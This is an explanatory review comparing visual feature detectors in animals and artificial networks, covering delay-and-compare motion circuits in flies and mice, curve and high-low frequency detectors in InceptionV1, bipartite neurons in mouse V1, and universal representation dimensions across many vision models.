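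According to The Transmitter, some octopus neurons responded to increases in light (ON) and others to decreases (OFF). Neighbouring neurons responded to neighbouring parts of the scene, as in vertebrates, and ON neurons in deeper layers had a stronger preference for small objects. The team did not yet know whether individual neurons are tuned to orientation. The octopus is good evidence for convergence on ON and OFF responses and on a map of the visual field, but not yet for convergence on edge detectors. *Neural Organization of the Optic Lobe Changes Steadily*, which describes the development of cuttlefish, compares the columns of the cephalopod optic lobe with those of mammalian cortex and suggests convergent evolution, but this anatomical similarity doesn't show what the neurons respond to.

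In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) inferred likely receptive fields from the connections in the fruit fly optic lobe and predicted that six cell types encode the local orientation of a stimulus. If recordings confirm this, insects will be a much clearer case of independent origin than owls.

### The same detectors in different layouts

The layout of orientation detectors varies more across species than the detectors themselves do. Cats and primates have orderly columns, while rodents have a scattered arrangement. Both layouts include detectors for all angles, so orientation tuning does not require columns. Pandey and colleagues fitted mouse and monkey receptive fields with one type of model, which suggests that the filters have much in common.

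This difference affects the choice of recording method. A method that averages over a small patch of cortex can detect a preferred angle in a monkey, because the neurons in the patch prefer similar angles. In a mouse, nearby neurons' preferences vary, so they largely cancel out in the average.

An ordinary convolutional network has neither layout. Its units have positions in the image, but the channels at each position come in an arbitrary order, so a filter for vertical edges has no particular neighbours. Most of the comparison methods described earlier also ignore the order of neurons, so a network can score highly against V1 without having columns. Some models that penalise wiring do form columns.

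### Detecting direction by delay and comparison

Motion detectors allow a more detailed comparison because researchers know much of the circuitry in both flies and mice. A single photoreceptor can't distinguish directions because it responds the same way whether a spot moves left or right. According to Borst, Haag and Mauss's *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion* (2019), a direction detector needs inputs from at least two places, different timing for those inputs, and a nonlinear way of combining them.

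A motion detector can compare signals from two photoreceptors, L on the left and R on the right. Suppose a bright spot takes 10 milliseconds to travel between them, and each photoreceptor gives a pulse of 1 when the spot passes. The detector delays the pulse from L by 10 milliseconds and multiplies it by the signal from R. If the spot moves right, it passes L at 0 milliseconds and R at 10, so the delayed pulse arrives at the same time as the pulse from R and the product is 1. If the spot moves left, it passes R at 0 milliseconds and L at 10, so the delayed pulse arrives at 20, after the pulse from R has ended, and the product stays at 0. A mirror-image detector delays R instead. Subtracting its output from the first detector's gives 1 for rightward motion and -1 for leftward motion.

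| | Spot moves right | Spot moves left |
|---|---|---|
| Delay L, multiply by R | 1 | 0 |
| Delay R, multiply by L | 0 | 1 |
| Difference | +1 | −1 |

Adding the signals instead of multiplying them would not work, since the two pulses would add up to 2 over time in either direction. In this example, a spot moving at half the speed would take 20 milliseconds and produce no output. A real cell responds to a range of speeds because a biological delay spreads the pulse out in time.

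This is the Hassenstein–Reichardt model, which its inventors based on the turning behaviour of walking beetles. Barlow and Levick proposed a variant for the rabbit retina in which the delayed signal blocks the undelayed one. A detector of this kind that prefers rightward motion passes the pulse from L unless a delayed pulse from R arrives at the same time. A leftward spot passes R at time 0 and L at time 10, so the delayed pulse from R blocks the one from L. A rightward spot passes L first, so nothing blocks its pulse. The Hassenstein–Reichardt model strengthens the response to motion in the preferred direction, while Barlow and Levick's variant suppresses the response to motion in the opposite direction.

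### Motion circuits in flies and mice

The fly splits visual signals into ON and OFF pathways before it computes direction. The first cells to signal direction are T4 cells in the ON pathway and T5 cells in the OFF pathway. Borst and colleagues review causal evidence from experiments that silenced these cells. With both types blocked, the large motion-sensitive neurons downstream stopped responding to motion, and walking flies no longer turned to follow a moving scene. Blocking only T4 removed flies' responses to moving bright edges, and blocking only T5 removed their responses to moving dark edges.

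T4 and T5 cells seem to combine both models. *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons* (Haag, Mishra and Borst, 2017) used calcium imaging to show that all subtypes of these cells strengthen responses to the preferred direction on one side of the receptive field and suppress responses to the opposite direction on the other side.

Mice compute the direction of motion in the retina, with the help of starburst amacrine cells. These flat neurons have branches that radiate from the centre, and each branch responds best to motion along its own direction. In *Analogous Convergence of Sustained and Transient Inputs*, Greene, Kim and Seung (2016) traced the inputs to ON starburst cells in electron microscope images. They found that cells with sustained responses and cells with brief ones connect to the branches at different distances from the centre, as the group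 had already shown for OFF starburst cells. Each branch therefore receives inputs from different places with different timing, as the delay-and-compare scheme requires.

Borst and Helmstaedter (2015), in *Common circuit design in fly and mammalian motion vision*, compare the motion circuits of flies and mammals. Both compute motion in parallel ON and OFF pathways by correlating signals with different timing. The two pathways converge at the next synapse, which gives four groups of neurons for four directions. The circuits differ after that. According to the Max Planck Society's *Surprising similarity in fly and mouse motion vision*, the merged signal in the mouse still covers a small part of the visual field and goes on to higher brain regions, while in the fly it has already reached neurons that pool over a large area and can steer the flight muscles.

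The agreement on four directions is less secure. Henning, Ramos-Traslosheros and colleagues recorded 3,537 T4 and T5 responses in 14 flies, over a wider region than earlier experiments had covered (*Populations of local direction–selective cells encode global motion patterns generated by self-motion*, 2022). They found six functional subtypes rather than four, with preferred directions that match the diagonals of the fly's hexagonal eye. Most recordings from a single depth showed only two or four of the subtypes, which could explain why earlier experiments found four. *Eye structure shapes neuron function in Drosophila motion vision* (2025) also links these cells' preferred directions to the eye's geometry.

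The fly's preferred directions change gradually across the visual field, so each subtype matches the pattern of motion that a particular movement of the fly creates. The mouse retina has a similar code with four patterns, for moving forwards, backwards, up and down. Henning and colleagues suggest that the fly needs more patterns because flight allows more kinds of movement. On this account, the general scheme is convergent, but the number of directions depends on the eye and how the animal moves.

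### Shared ancestry or independent invention

Flies and mice last had a common ancestor about 550 million years ago. Borst and Helmstaedter left open whether their motion circuits descend from one that this ancestor already had or evolved separately. *Comparisons between the ON- and OFF-edge motion pathways in the Drosophila brain* notes that separate groups found evidence for delay-and-compare circuits in beetles, flies and rabbits. That the groups worked separately doesn't show that the circuits evolved separately, and beetles and flies are both insects.

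Starburst cells have been found in zebrafish, which implies that this cell type is at least 400 million years old (Yoshimatsu and Baden, 2024, *New twists in the evolution of retinal direction selectivity*). But the zebrafish cells were only weakly direction selective. If this isn't a technical artefact, starburst cells may have evolved for another purpose, and mammals may have only later used them to detect motion. In that case, mice can't have inherited their motion circuit directly from an ancestor they shared with flies.

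The argument has gaps. The zebrafish were larvae with very small eyes, and weak selectivity in a living fish doesn't prove weak selectivity in its ancestors. *The vertebrate retina* reports that fish and salamanders have direction-selective cells in the output layer of the retina, but nobody knows how these relate to the mammalian circuit. Independent origin seems more likely for flies and mice, at least for the detailed wiring, but it is less certain than it would be for an octopus, whose common ancestor with vertebrates couldn't see.

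Similar circuits within one animal may not have evolved independently. Shinomiya, Takemura and colleagues (2015), in *A common evolutionary origin for the ON- and OFF-edge motion detection pathways*, argue that the fly's T4 and T5 pathways, which look like separate solutions to one problem, may descend from a single ancestral pathway. If they do, they shouldn't be counted as two cases of convergence. One nervous system can also compute the same feature at more than one stage. UCSF's *How Your Eyes and Brain Sense the Direction of a Motion* (2026) describes brain cells that work out direction on their own as well as receiving it from the eye.

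### A network with the wiring of a fly

Researchers can rerun a model with different wiring, which they can't do with evolution. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built an artificial network from the fly's connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which. It has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, arranged in 721 columns. Like a convolutional network, it uses the same connections in every column. The synapse counts come from electron microscopy and the signs of the connections from genetic data. That left only 734 parameters to learn, mostly the strength of a single synapse for each pair of connected cell types.

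The team trained 50 such networks to estimate motion in film clips, without using any recordings of neural activity. They then compared the ten best networks with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The median prediction gave the correct ON or OFF preference for all 32 cell types whose preference was known. The networks also developed direction selectivity in T4 and T5 cells but not in the cells that provide their input, as in the living fly.

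Further tests separated the effects of wiring and training. Networks with the same wiring but random values for the free parameters still predicted ON and OFF preferences accurately, but they predicted direction selectivity poorly. Even trained networks predicted poorly when they included only which cell types connect, and not which individual neurons. With individual connections but no synapse counts, they could predict that a cell was direction selective, but not which direction it preferred. So the ON and OFF preferences follow largely from the signs of the connections, while direction selectivity needs both the detailed wiring and training on the task.

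Wiring and task together didn't determine every feature. One subtype, T4c, prefers upward motion in real flies. Among the 50 networks, some had a T4c that preferred upward motion, some downward, and some neither. Their average task errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively, so the upward networks performed best, but their error was less than half a percent below that of the downward networks. The downward networks had also swapped the ON and OFF preferences of Mi4 and Mi9, two cell types that inhibit T4c. Measuring only T4c's direction preference could therefore rule out the networks with the wrong inputs.

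In the model, T4 cells suppress their voltage response to motion opposite their preferred direction but do not amplify their response to motion in the preferred direction. This agrees with voltage recordings from flies but not with the calcium imaging of Haag and colleagues, so exactly how T4 cells compute direction remains in dispute. The model's simplifications may affect this result. It omits electrical synapses and chemicals that modulate activity, and it is trained only on motion, although the real circuit has other functions. It also gets at least one input cell, Tm4, wrong.

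Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that the method works partly because each fly neuron connects to few others, which leaves fewer ways to perform the task. They tested this on artificial networks that classify handwritten digits, where they could check every prediction. They retrained copies of these networks given only a list of which units were connected. The median correlation between the copies' units and the originals was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80% did. When the copies also had rough estimates of connection strength, the correlation exceeded 0.9 at every density.

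## Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors

Edge detectors turn up in so many systems that finding them again reveals little about how far convergence goes. Features from slightly later stages are a harder test, since a network could combine edges in many ways. In 2020 and 2021, researchers based mainly at OpenAI examined two such features in Circuits, a series of articles about the inner workings of image classifiers. Curve detectors respond to arcs of a particular orientation, and high-low frequency detectors respond to fine texture on one side of a boundary and coarse or smooth content on the other. The opening essay, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), included both among its examples of universality, its speculative claim that different networks develop analogous features and connect them in analogous ways.

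The curve detectors were not very surprising, because neuroscientists already knew of curvature-sensitive neurons, but the Circuits researchers had not expected the high-low frequency detectors.

### Ten curve units in InceptionV1

The Circuits group worked mostly on InceptionV1, a 2014 convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studied ten units in its mixed3b layer. The paper points out that "this unit detects curves" can mean several things: that curves themselves cause the response, that the unit responds to many kinds of curve, that it has no other function, or that the whole family of units covers every orientation.

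To test the causal claim, they used feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase one unit's activation. It always produced curves, even when they also optimised for a varied set of images.

Ordinary photographs were harder to interpret. Many of the images that most strongly activated unit 3b:379 showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. The team traced the activation back to the layer below and found that it came from the clocks' curved outlines. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and images with no curve. Images that strongly activated the unit reliably contained curves. But the unit was active in only about 11% of cases, and usually weakly. With each image weighted by the activation it caused, curves and imperfect curves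 accounted for 55% of the unit's output.

Some of the remaining 45% is labelling error, because the tracing revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. Even so, the figure makes a second function more plausible than the feature visualisations do, though it comes from only one unit and one labeller.

Drawn curves gave the researchers full control over the image. The best ones raised a curve detector's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference, and the detectors responded to curves with a wide range of radii. Two straight lines meeting at an angle produced a weaker response, which grew as the researchers rounded off the corner. But barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations, so a detector that is good on average can still be unreliable for a particular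 curve.

### Building curves from edges

An arc is a row of short edges whose angle changes steadily. At the top of a circle, the edge rises on the left, is level in the middle and falls on the right. A unit with positive weights from edge detectors in that arrangement will respond to the arc. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from InceptionV1's weights how its curve units combine lines and edges, then set the weights of a small network by hand using the same ideas. The handmade units responded to drawn curves much as the trained ones did, across a range of radii and orientations. This supports their account more strongly than a plausible reading of the weights alone, since a wrong account would probably have produced units that behaved differently.

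InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors over several layers. Its third convolutional layer has units for small concentric curves and for lines with short perpendicular lines attached. The next layer, mixed3a, has curve detectors that also respond weakly to curves rotated 180 degrees from the preferred one. The curve detectors in mixed3b no longer have this "echo". One layer later, units start to respond to curves that are parts of objects. The photographs that activate one of these units show the rims of cups and pans viewed from an angle, though the unit otherwise looks like a detector for upward-facing curves with puzzling extra responses at two other angles.

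Whether to call that last unit a curve detector is a matter of judgement. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, the group's catalogue of these units, acknowledges that many of its families are groupings made for convenience.

Cammarata and colleagues reported curve detectors in every vision model they had explored in detail. In many models, these units also have a weak preference for small lines perpendicular to the curve, which the researchers called combing. Combing also appears in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, instead of ImageNet. It may arise because wheels and clock faces make such lines common, or it may be a side effect of an easy way to wire a curve detector, but the researchers did not favour any explanation.

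This recurrence is compatible with the results of Li and colleagues, in whose networks most units from the third layer on had no close counterpart, because a family can recur even if its individual members don't. Suppose two networks each have ten curve detectors, spaced 36 degrees apart. If one network's units prefer 0, 36, 72 degrees and so on, and the other's prefer 18, 54, 90 and so on, both families cover the full circle but no unit has an exact match in the other network. The Circuits researchers' claim of universality is about families, so it is weaker than a claim that individual units match.

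It also rests on convolutional networks. Measuring the same tuning curves in vision transformers would test whether curve detectors depend on convolution.

### Missing orientations

The tuning curves of the ten units in mixed3b did not cover all orientations evenly, leaving two large gaps and some smaller ones. The gaps were partly explained by "double curve" units, each of which responds to curves in two very different orientations.

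Researchers suspected that such units were a sign of superposition, in which a network represents features as combinations of units, allowing it to represent more features than it has units. Suppose a left-facing curve activates units A and B, and a right-facing curve activates A and C. Unit A looks like a double curve detector, and its response alone doesn't show which curve is present, but the combination of active units does.

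Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for these combinations with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites the activity $x$ of a layer as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a direction in the layer's activity, and $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present. As in Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, a penalty keeps most of the $f_i$ at or near zero for any one input, but the method decomposes a trained network's activity instead of pixels. For mixed3b, Gorton used eight times as many features as units.

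Some of the features closely matched the known curve units, and others responded to curves at orientations that no unit had covered. A double curve unit split mainly into two single curve features, one for each of its curves, and a leftover double curve feature. Gorton suspected that the leftover feature was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. In these, the double curve feature's highest activation fell, and those of the two single curve features rose.

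So a researcher comparing individual units would have wrongly concluded that some orientations were missing from InceptionV1. But how the double curve unit splits depends on a penalty the researcher chooses, and Gorton describes the paper as a very early report based on examples, not a systematic survey.

### Curvature in macaque V4

Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor tested neurons in macaque V4 with a set of simple shapes. Many of the neurons responded to a particular curvature at a particular position around the shape's boundary, such as a sharp bulge at the upper right. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) gave the same 362 shapes to AlexNet, treating each unit as if it were a recorded neuron. They found units with similar tuning to boundary curvature.

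Using the same stimuli makes this comparison fairer than matching the photographs that most activate a network's unit with those that most activate a neuron. AlexNet was not trained on neural data or on the shapes, so neither can explain the resemblance. Part of the result was predictable, however. In the published peer review of the AlexNet study, reviewers noted that convolution makes the network's units respond to a shape in different places, and that earlier experiments had already shown V2 and V4 to be sensitive to curved borders. The reviewers did not think the important question was whether some correspondence existed.

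The match with InceptionV1's curve units is looser. Those units tolerate a wide range of radii, whereas the V4 neurons' responses depend on how sharply the boundary bends. Cammarata and colleagues mention another possible parallel. Another team searched for the images that most excited a neuron in macaque V4, and one of the best was a circular shape with lines sticking out of it, which resembles combing. As Cammarata and colleagues acknowledge, this is weak evidence because it comes from a single neuron.

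### Fine texture beside coarse texture

Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles in a given distance. Feathers and printed text contain high frequencies, and a blurred background contains mostly low ones. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes fifteen units in InceptionV1's mixed3a layer that respond when high frequencies lie on one side and low frequencies on the other.

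Some of the photographs that most activated one high-low frequency detector showed a hummingbird's head feathers or the latticework of a microphone against a blurred background. Others showed a watermark's text, or the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen. The units therefore respond to a change in texture whether or not it coincides with the edge of an object. Schubert and colleagues also used synthetic images to vary the angle of the boundary between high- and low-frequency regions and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each unit preferred a limited range of angles, and together the units covered all 360 degrees.

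The weights show how the detectors work. Schubert and colleagues factorised the connections from earlier layers, which means that they approximated a large table of weights by a few simple patterns. Two patterns were enough to capture most of the structure. If $W_{c,p}$ is the weight from channel $c$ at position $p$, then roughly

$$W_{c,p} \approx h_c\, s_p + l_c\, t_p, \qquad t_p \approx -s_p$$

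The numbers $h_c$ pick out channels that respond to high frequencies, and $l_c$ those that respond to low ones. The spatial patterns $s_p$ and $t_p$ are nearly mirror images in sign, so where one excites, the other inhibits. Write $H_p$ and $L_p$ for the total high- and low-frequency signals at position $p$. The unit's input is then approximately

$$\sum_p s_p\,(H_p - L_p)$$

In an example with just two positions, $s = +1$ on the left and $-1$ on the right. Fine texture on the left ($H=1$, $L=0$) and a smooth surface on the right ($H=0$, $L=1$) give $1 + 1 = 2$. Fine texture on both sides gives $1 - 1 = 0$. A smooth surface on the left and fine texture on the right give $-2$, which the unit's nonlinear function turns into zero.

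All fifteen units use the same two groups of channels, arranged at different angles. Tests with uniform patterns confirmed that one group responds to high frequencies and the other to low ones, mostly regardless of the pattern's orientation.

In the next layer, high-low frequency detectors mainly support boundary detectors. Of the 20 units they connect to most strongly, eight help to detect boundaries. These later units often respond regardless of which side has the finer texture. For instance, one vertical boundary detector receives strong excitation from high-low units of both polarities, as well as input from detectors of edges, colour contrast and line ends. A frequency change is thus one of several clues to where one object ends and another begins.

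Schubert and colleagues found similar individual units in three other convolutional networks. The units were about 33% of the way through InceptionV1 and InceptionV4, and about 29% of the way through AlexNet and ResNetV2-50. This agreement is only approximate, because AlexNet has so few layers that moving the detectors one layer would change their relative depth by more than ten percentage points. A version of AlexNet trained on scenes also had some possible examples.

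The high-low frequency detectors were also built similarly across networks. In AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and another Inception network, the weights again separated into a high-frequency and a low-frequency factor, with nearly opposite spatial patterns. Schubert and colleagues recovered these factors in networks without InceptionV1's bottleneck, a narrow layer just before mixed3a that squeezes the signals into a small number of channels. This addresses the concern that the bottleneck might have produced the factorisation in InceptionV1. However, they did not count how often such units appear across many training runs, and they found their examples by searching for units that resemble InceptionV1's.

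### Neurons with a fixed half and a variable half

Mice may have a biological counterpart. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked which image best drives a V1 neuron, and also how much that image can change before the response drops. There are far too many possible images to test on an animal, so they built a digital twin, a network trained to predict the responses of recorded neurons.

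On the first day, the researchers showed awake mice 5,100 photographs while imaging calcium signals from thousands of neurons. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's responses and used the networks to create new images. On the second day, they showed the mice these images while recording from the same neurons. Across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.71 after correction for noise, which corresponds to about half the variance that a perfect model could explain.

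For each neuron, the team first found the most exciting image according to the model. They then made 20 varied copies by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\!\left(0.85-\frac{r_i}{r_{\text{best}}},\,0\right)-\lambda\min_{i,j} d(I_i,I_j)$$

where $r_i$ is the predicted response to image $I_i$, $r_{\text{best}}$ is the response to the most exciting image, and $d$ is the distance between two images in pixels. The first term penalises any image predicted to fall below 85% of the best response. The second pushes the two most similar images apart. Using the average distance instead would have allowed a bad solution, with two tight clusters of near-identical images far from each other.

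On model neurons with known properties, the method worked as it should. Simulated simple cells gave nearly identical images, and simulated complex cells gave the same stripes in different positions. Some mouse neurons behaved in these familiar ways. In many others, the receptive field had two parts. One part of the image stayed the same in all 20 copies, and the other looked like different crops of a single texture. Ding and colleagues call these neurons bipartite, and describe their images as

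$$I = m_V\,T + m_F\,I_{\text{best}}$$

where $T$ is a random crop of a texture and the masks $m_V$ and $m_F$ select the variable and fixed parts of the receptive field.

When shown to eight mice, the varied images drove 500 neurons at 75% of their response to the best image, a statistically clear shortfall from the predicted 85%. The varied images were still far more effective than the controls. Images made by changing the best image in random directions, by less than any of the varied images differed from it, produced only 55% of the response to the varied images. Natural image patches that were equally close to the best image produced 63%. The neurons' tolerance therefore depends on the kind of change as well as its size.

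Other tests supported the division into two parts. Images built from the formula above drove the neurons at 86% of the level of the original varied images, compared with 31% when the texture filled the whole receptive field. A classifier that read the activity of the V1 population could also tell which of two varied images the mouse was seeing, with a median accuracy of 80%. This suggests that mice can tell the varied images apart despite their poor eyesight.

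According to the model, about 77% of neurons preferred higher spatial frequencies in the variable part than in the fixed part, and about 5% preferred the reverse. Ding and colleagues then replaced the bird and the background with striped patterns in photographs of birds with hand-drawn outlines. For 99.1% of model neurons, the preferred image contained a boundary between two patterns. Chance alone would give a high figure, since three of the four kinds of image had such a boundary, but most simulated simple and complex cells preferred uniform stripes. The patterns on either side of the preferred boundary differed only in frequency for 39.2% of neurons, only in orientation for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%.

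### How close the two detectors are

A bipartite neuron and a high-low frequency detector can both respond to feathers against a blurred background. They differ in what they ignore.

| | High-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 | Bipartite neurons in mouse V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-textured side | Fine texture, mostly regardless of its angle | Usually the variable part: any crop of a preferred texture |
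| Other side | Coarse or smooth content, mostly regardless of its angle | Usually the fixed part: one particular pattern |
| Difference in frequency | Defines the feature | Present in about 77% of neurons |
| Wiring | Two groups of channels with opposite spatial patterns | Not known in comparable detail |
| Main evidence | Synthetic images and weights | Responses of living neurons for the two parts; model predictions for frequency |

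Moving the feathers a little should leave both responses intact. Replacing the blurred side with a different blurred pattern should affect the mouse neuron much more. When Ding and colleagues filled the fixed part with random pieces of photographs, the response fell to 55% of its original level, but the random pieces may also have changed the frequency contrast. Their preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, describes a stronger control, in which the team let both parts vary and optimised a separate texture for each. The resulting images drove the model neurons at only 69% of the level of the bipartite images. A frequency contrast is therefore not enough to describe what most of these neurons prefer.

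The abstract of the preprint's April 2025 version said that similar high-low frequency patterns strongly activate certain artificial units, and suggested that "universal visual representations" govern both biological and artificial systems. The published abstract omits this, but the discussion still says, more cautiously, that bipartite invariance with a frequency bias may be common to both. In both versions, the discussion bases the parallel on Schubert and colleagues' description of the artificial units. A direct test would run the mouse procedure on those units and check whether one side of the pattern stays fixed.

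Schubert and colleagues did something close to this for one unit. They used feature visualisation to produce a varied set of images that all activated it strongly, and every image contained the frequency contrast. They did not report whether a specific pattern on the low-frequency side also stayed the same across the images.

The mouse wiring data also don't show whether bipartite neurons receive separate high- and low-frequency inputs, as InceptionV1's detectors do. In a separate dataset that combines recorded activity with a map of synapses, Ding and colleagues compared 706 connected pairs of V1 neurons with pairs whose branches came close but did not connect. The receiving neuron tolerated more image variation than the sending one, and the increase was slightly larger for connected pairs, at 0.16 versus 0.14 on a scale where simple cells score about 0 and complex cells about 1. This fits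 the old idea that neurons build tolerance by combining less tolerant inputs.

### Studying neurons through a convolutional network

The digital twin is itself a convolutional network with three layers. If such networks tend to form detectors for texture boundaries, the twin's detectors might come from its architecture rather than from the mouse data. Their resemblance to the detectors in InceptionV1 would then not be evidence that the mouse has them too.

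The best evidence that the features exist outside the digital twin is that the synthesized images drove the real neurons much better than the controls did. As further support, Ding and colleagues fitted the same kind of network to simulated cells and recovered the classical properties. They also repeated the image synthesis with another model architecture and got similar images for each neuron, though this check is only partly independent because the second architecture also has a convolutional core. Electrode recordings gave similar results to calcium imaging, which makes an imaging artefact unlikely but doesn't remove the dependence on a model.

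These answers are stronger for the two-part structure than for the frequency preference. The 77% figure and the preference for boundaries between striped patterns are the twin's predictions, and Ding and colleagues did not test them in the same way on living neurons. The animals also saw only images that the researchers had obtained using the twin or chosen as controls, so a neuron might respond just as strongly to another kind of image for which the twin wrongly predicts a weak response.

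### Neurons with a non-preferred feature

Searching for the images that excite a neuron most can also miss the features that suppress it. In 2026, neuroscientists reported that many neurons in the visual cortex of macaques and mice have what they called dual-feature selectivity, meaning that one feature raises their activity and another lowers it. A neuron can show this only if it fires at a moderate rate even when the animal sees a plain grey screen, because a silent neuron's activity can't fall any further.

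The team built digital twins of 443 neurons in macaque V1 and 205 in V4 and ran 1.2 million photographs through them. Most neurons had graded responses instead of firing strongly for only a few images. For these neurons, the photographs with the lowest predicted responses resembled one another about as much as those with the highest. For example, one type of curved contour might excite a V4 neuron and a particular texture might suppress it. The exciting and suppressing features had no consistent relation, such as opposite orientations, and a feature that suppressed one neuron often excited another.

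An image's similarity to a V4 neuron's best and worst photographs explained an average of 23% of the variance in the predicted responses of the graded neurons and 13% in the others, so the two features describe a limited part of what these neurons do. The evidence from living neurons is also weaker than in Ding and colleagues' experiment. The team checked the predicted extremes against recorded responses to 75 or 150 test photographs, but did not show the monkeys new images designed to suppress particular neurons.

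InceptionV1's curve detectors also respond negatively to some images, but only before the nonlinear function is applied. Curves facing the wrong way drive the weighted sum of unit 3b:379 strongly negative, while photographs without curves leave it near zero. The function then sets all negative values to zero, so the next layer receives the same signal for an opposing curve as for many images with no curve. A neuron with a baseline firing rate can pass that difference on by firing below its baseline. Comparing only the most exciting images would therefore make neurons and curve detectors look more alike than they are.

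## Object-level features shared by networks, monkeys and people

Experimenters can draw edges, curves and texture boundaries, vary them step by step and plot a tuning curve. They can't do this for "food" or "animal", so researchers who study later features start from responses to thousands of photographs. They break each network's responses into dimensions, which are axes along which images vary, and measure how often each dimension recurs in other, separately trained networks. Dimensions that recur in many of them are called universal.

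### Predicting dimensions from other networks and from brains

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) tested whether networks resemble the brain because of their particular designs or because of features that most networks learn. They split each layer's activity into principal components and gave each component two scores. Principal components are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activity varies along them.

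For the universality score, they used linear regression to predict the component from another network's units, repeated this with every other network in the set and took the median correlation. For the brain-similarity score, they predicted the same component from people's brain activity, measured with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in small blocks of tissue. This reverses the usual encoding model and shows which parts of a network have a counterpart in the brain. The recordings came from eight people who all saw the same 872 photographs.

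Chen and Bonner's 2024 preprint of the same title describes four sets of networks. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks with 18 and 50 layers.

| Networks | What differs between them | Dimensions scored |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ResNet-18 | Random starting weights | 36,596 |
| 19 ImageNet classifiers | Architecture | 149,743 |
| 9 ResNet-50 | Training task | 43,132 |
| 20 untrained ResNet-18 | Random weights | 9,413 |

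The second set included convolutional networks, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers. MLP-Mixers combine information from different image patches through fully connected layers instead of convolution or attention.

In all three trained sets, most dimensions scored near zero on both measures, and a small group scored high on both. Hardly any scored high on brain similarity but low on universality, as a brain-like dimension would if only transformers had it, for example because of self-attention. The pattern held in both early and late layers. It also held when Chen and Bonner replaced the regression with the single best-matching unit or component, so flexible fitting doesn't explain it. But they kept only each channel's strongest response anywhere in the image, so their scores can't show whether architectures differ in where in the image they represent a feature.

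Untrained networks also had dimensions in common, but these had much lower brain-similarity scores than the shared dimensions of trained networks.

The number of universal dimensions is small partly because every principal component counts equally, including those along which the activity hardly varies. The first components tend to be more universal, although some of the first ten score as low as much later ones.

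Chen and Bonner then reduced each network to its ten or five most universal dimensions and compared it with the brain by representational similarity analysis. The trained networks' scores rose slightly. So a standard comparison with fMRI depends on very little of what a network represents, and two networks could get the same score even if they differed in nearly everything else.

These few dimensions capture more than brightness or colour. In the second-to-last layer of the networks trained on different tasks, the 100 most universal dimensions grouped photographs of people, sports, animals and food by subject. The similarity of images on these dimensions correlated with the similarity of their captions at 0.35. The correlation was 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions and 0.03 for the most universal dimensions of untrained networks.

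Hosseini, Casto and colleagues (2024), in *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, studied individual stimuli instead of dimensions. They developed a method for choosing sentences and images on which models agree strongly or weakly, and found that the models' match to the brain depended on this agreement. They conclude that high-performing networks match the brain because both have converged on the same representations. But the images may also differ in something simpler. For example, a photograph of one clear object might raise both the agreement among networks and their match to the brain, even if the less shared features also have counterparts in the brain. CCN's *Community Event*, a 2025 conference debate between proponents and critics of universal representation, included the question of whether unshared features are necessarily unlike the brain's.

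### Fifty dimensions from each of 162 models

Principal components are hard to interpret because a single component can contrast food with vehicles and also bright images with dark ones. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) used a method that tends to give simpler dimensions and asked people what they saw in them. They studied 162 models: 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers, 9 MLP-Mixers and 3 hybrids. Most of the models came from a 2024 survey by Conwell and colleagues. The images were 22,248 photographs from THINGS, a database of everyday objects, with 12 photographs for each of 1,854 categories.

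For each model, Mahner and colleagues took the activity $z_i$ that image $i$ produced in the second-to-last layer and computed the similarity of every pair of images,

$$S_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical activity gives 1 and very different activity gives nearly 0. They then looked for a table $W$ with one row per image, 50 columns and no negative numbers, such that

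$$S_{ij}\approx\sum_{k=1}^{50}W_{ik}W_{jk}$$

Each column is a dimension, and its entries, called loadings, measure how strongly each image belongs to it. If a dog and a wolf both have a loading of 0.9 on one dimension and 0 on the rest, their similarity is 0.81. A spoon with a loading of 0 on that dimension has a similarity of 0 to both. Because no loading is negative, a dimension can never reduce the similarity of two images. This favours dimensions that stand for one group of images over dimensions that contrast two groups.

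The universality of dimension $k$ in model $m$ is its average agreement with its partners in the other models:

$$U(m,k)=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m'\neq m}\cos^2\!\left(w_{m,k},\,w_{m',\pi(k)}\right)$$

Here $M$ is 162, $w_{m,k}$ is the column of loadings, and $\pi(k)$ is the partner that strict one-to-one matching assigns. The squared cosine is 1 if both columns have the same proportions. It is 0.5 if one dimension loads equally on 100 dogs and 100 wolves and the other loads equally on only the 100 dogs. Before averaging, the team corrected each value for chance by shuffling the images, much as Gröger and colleagues did.

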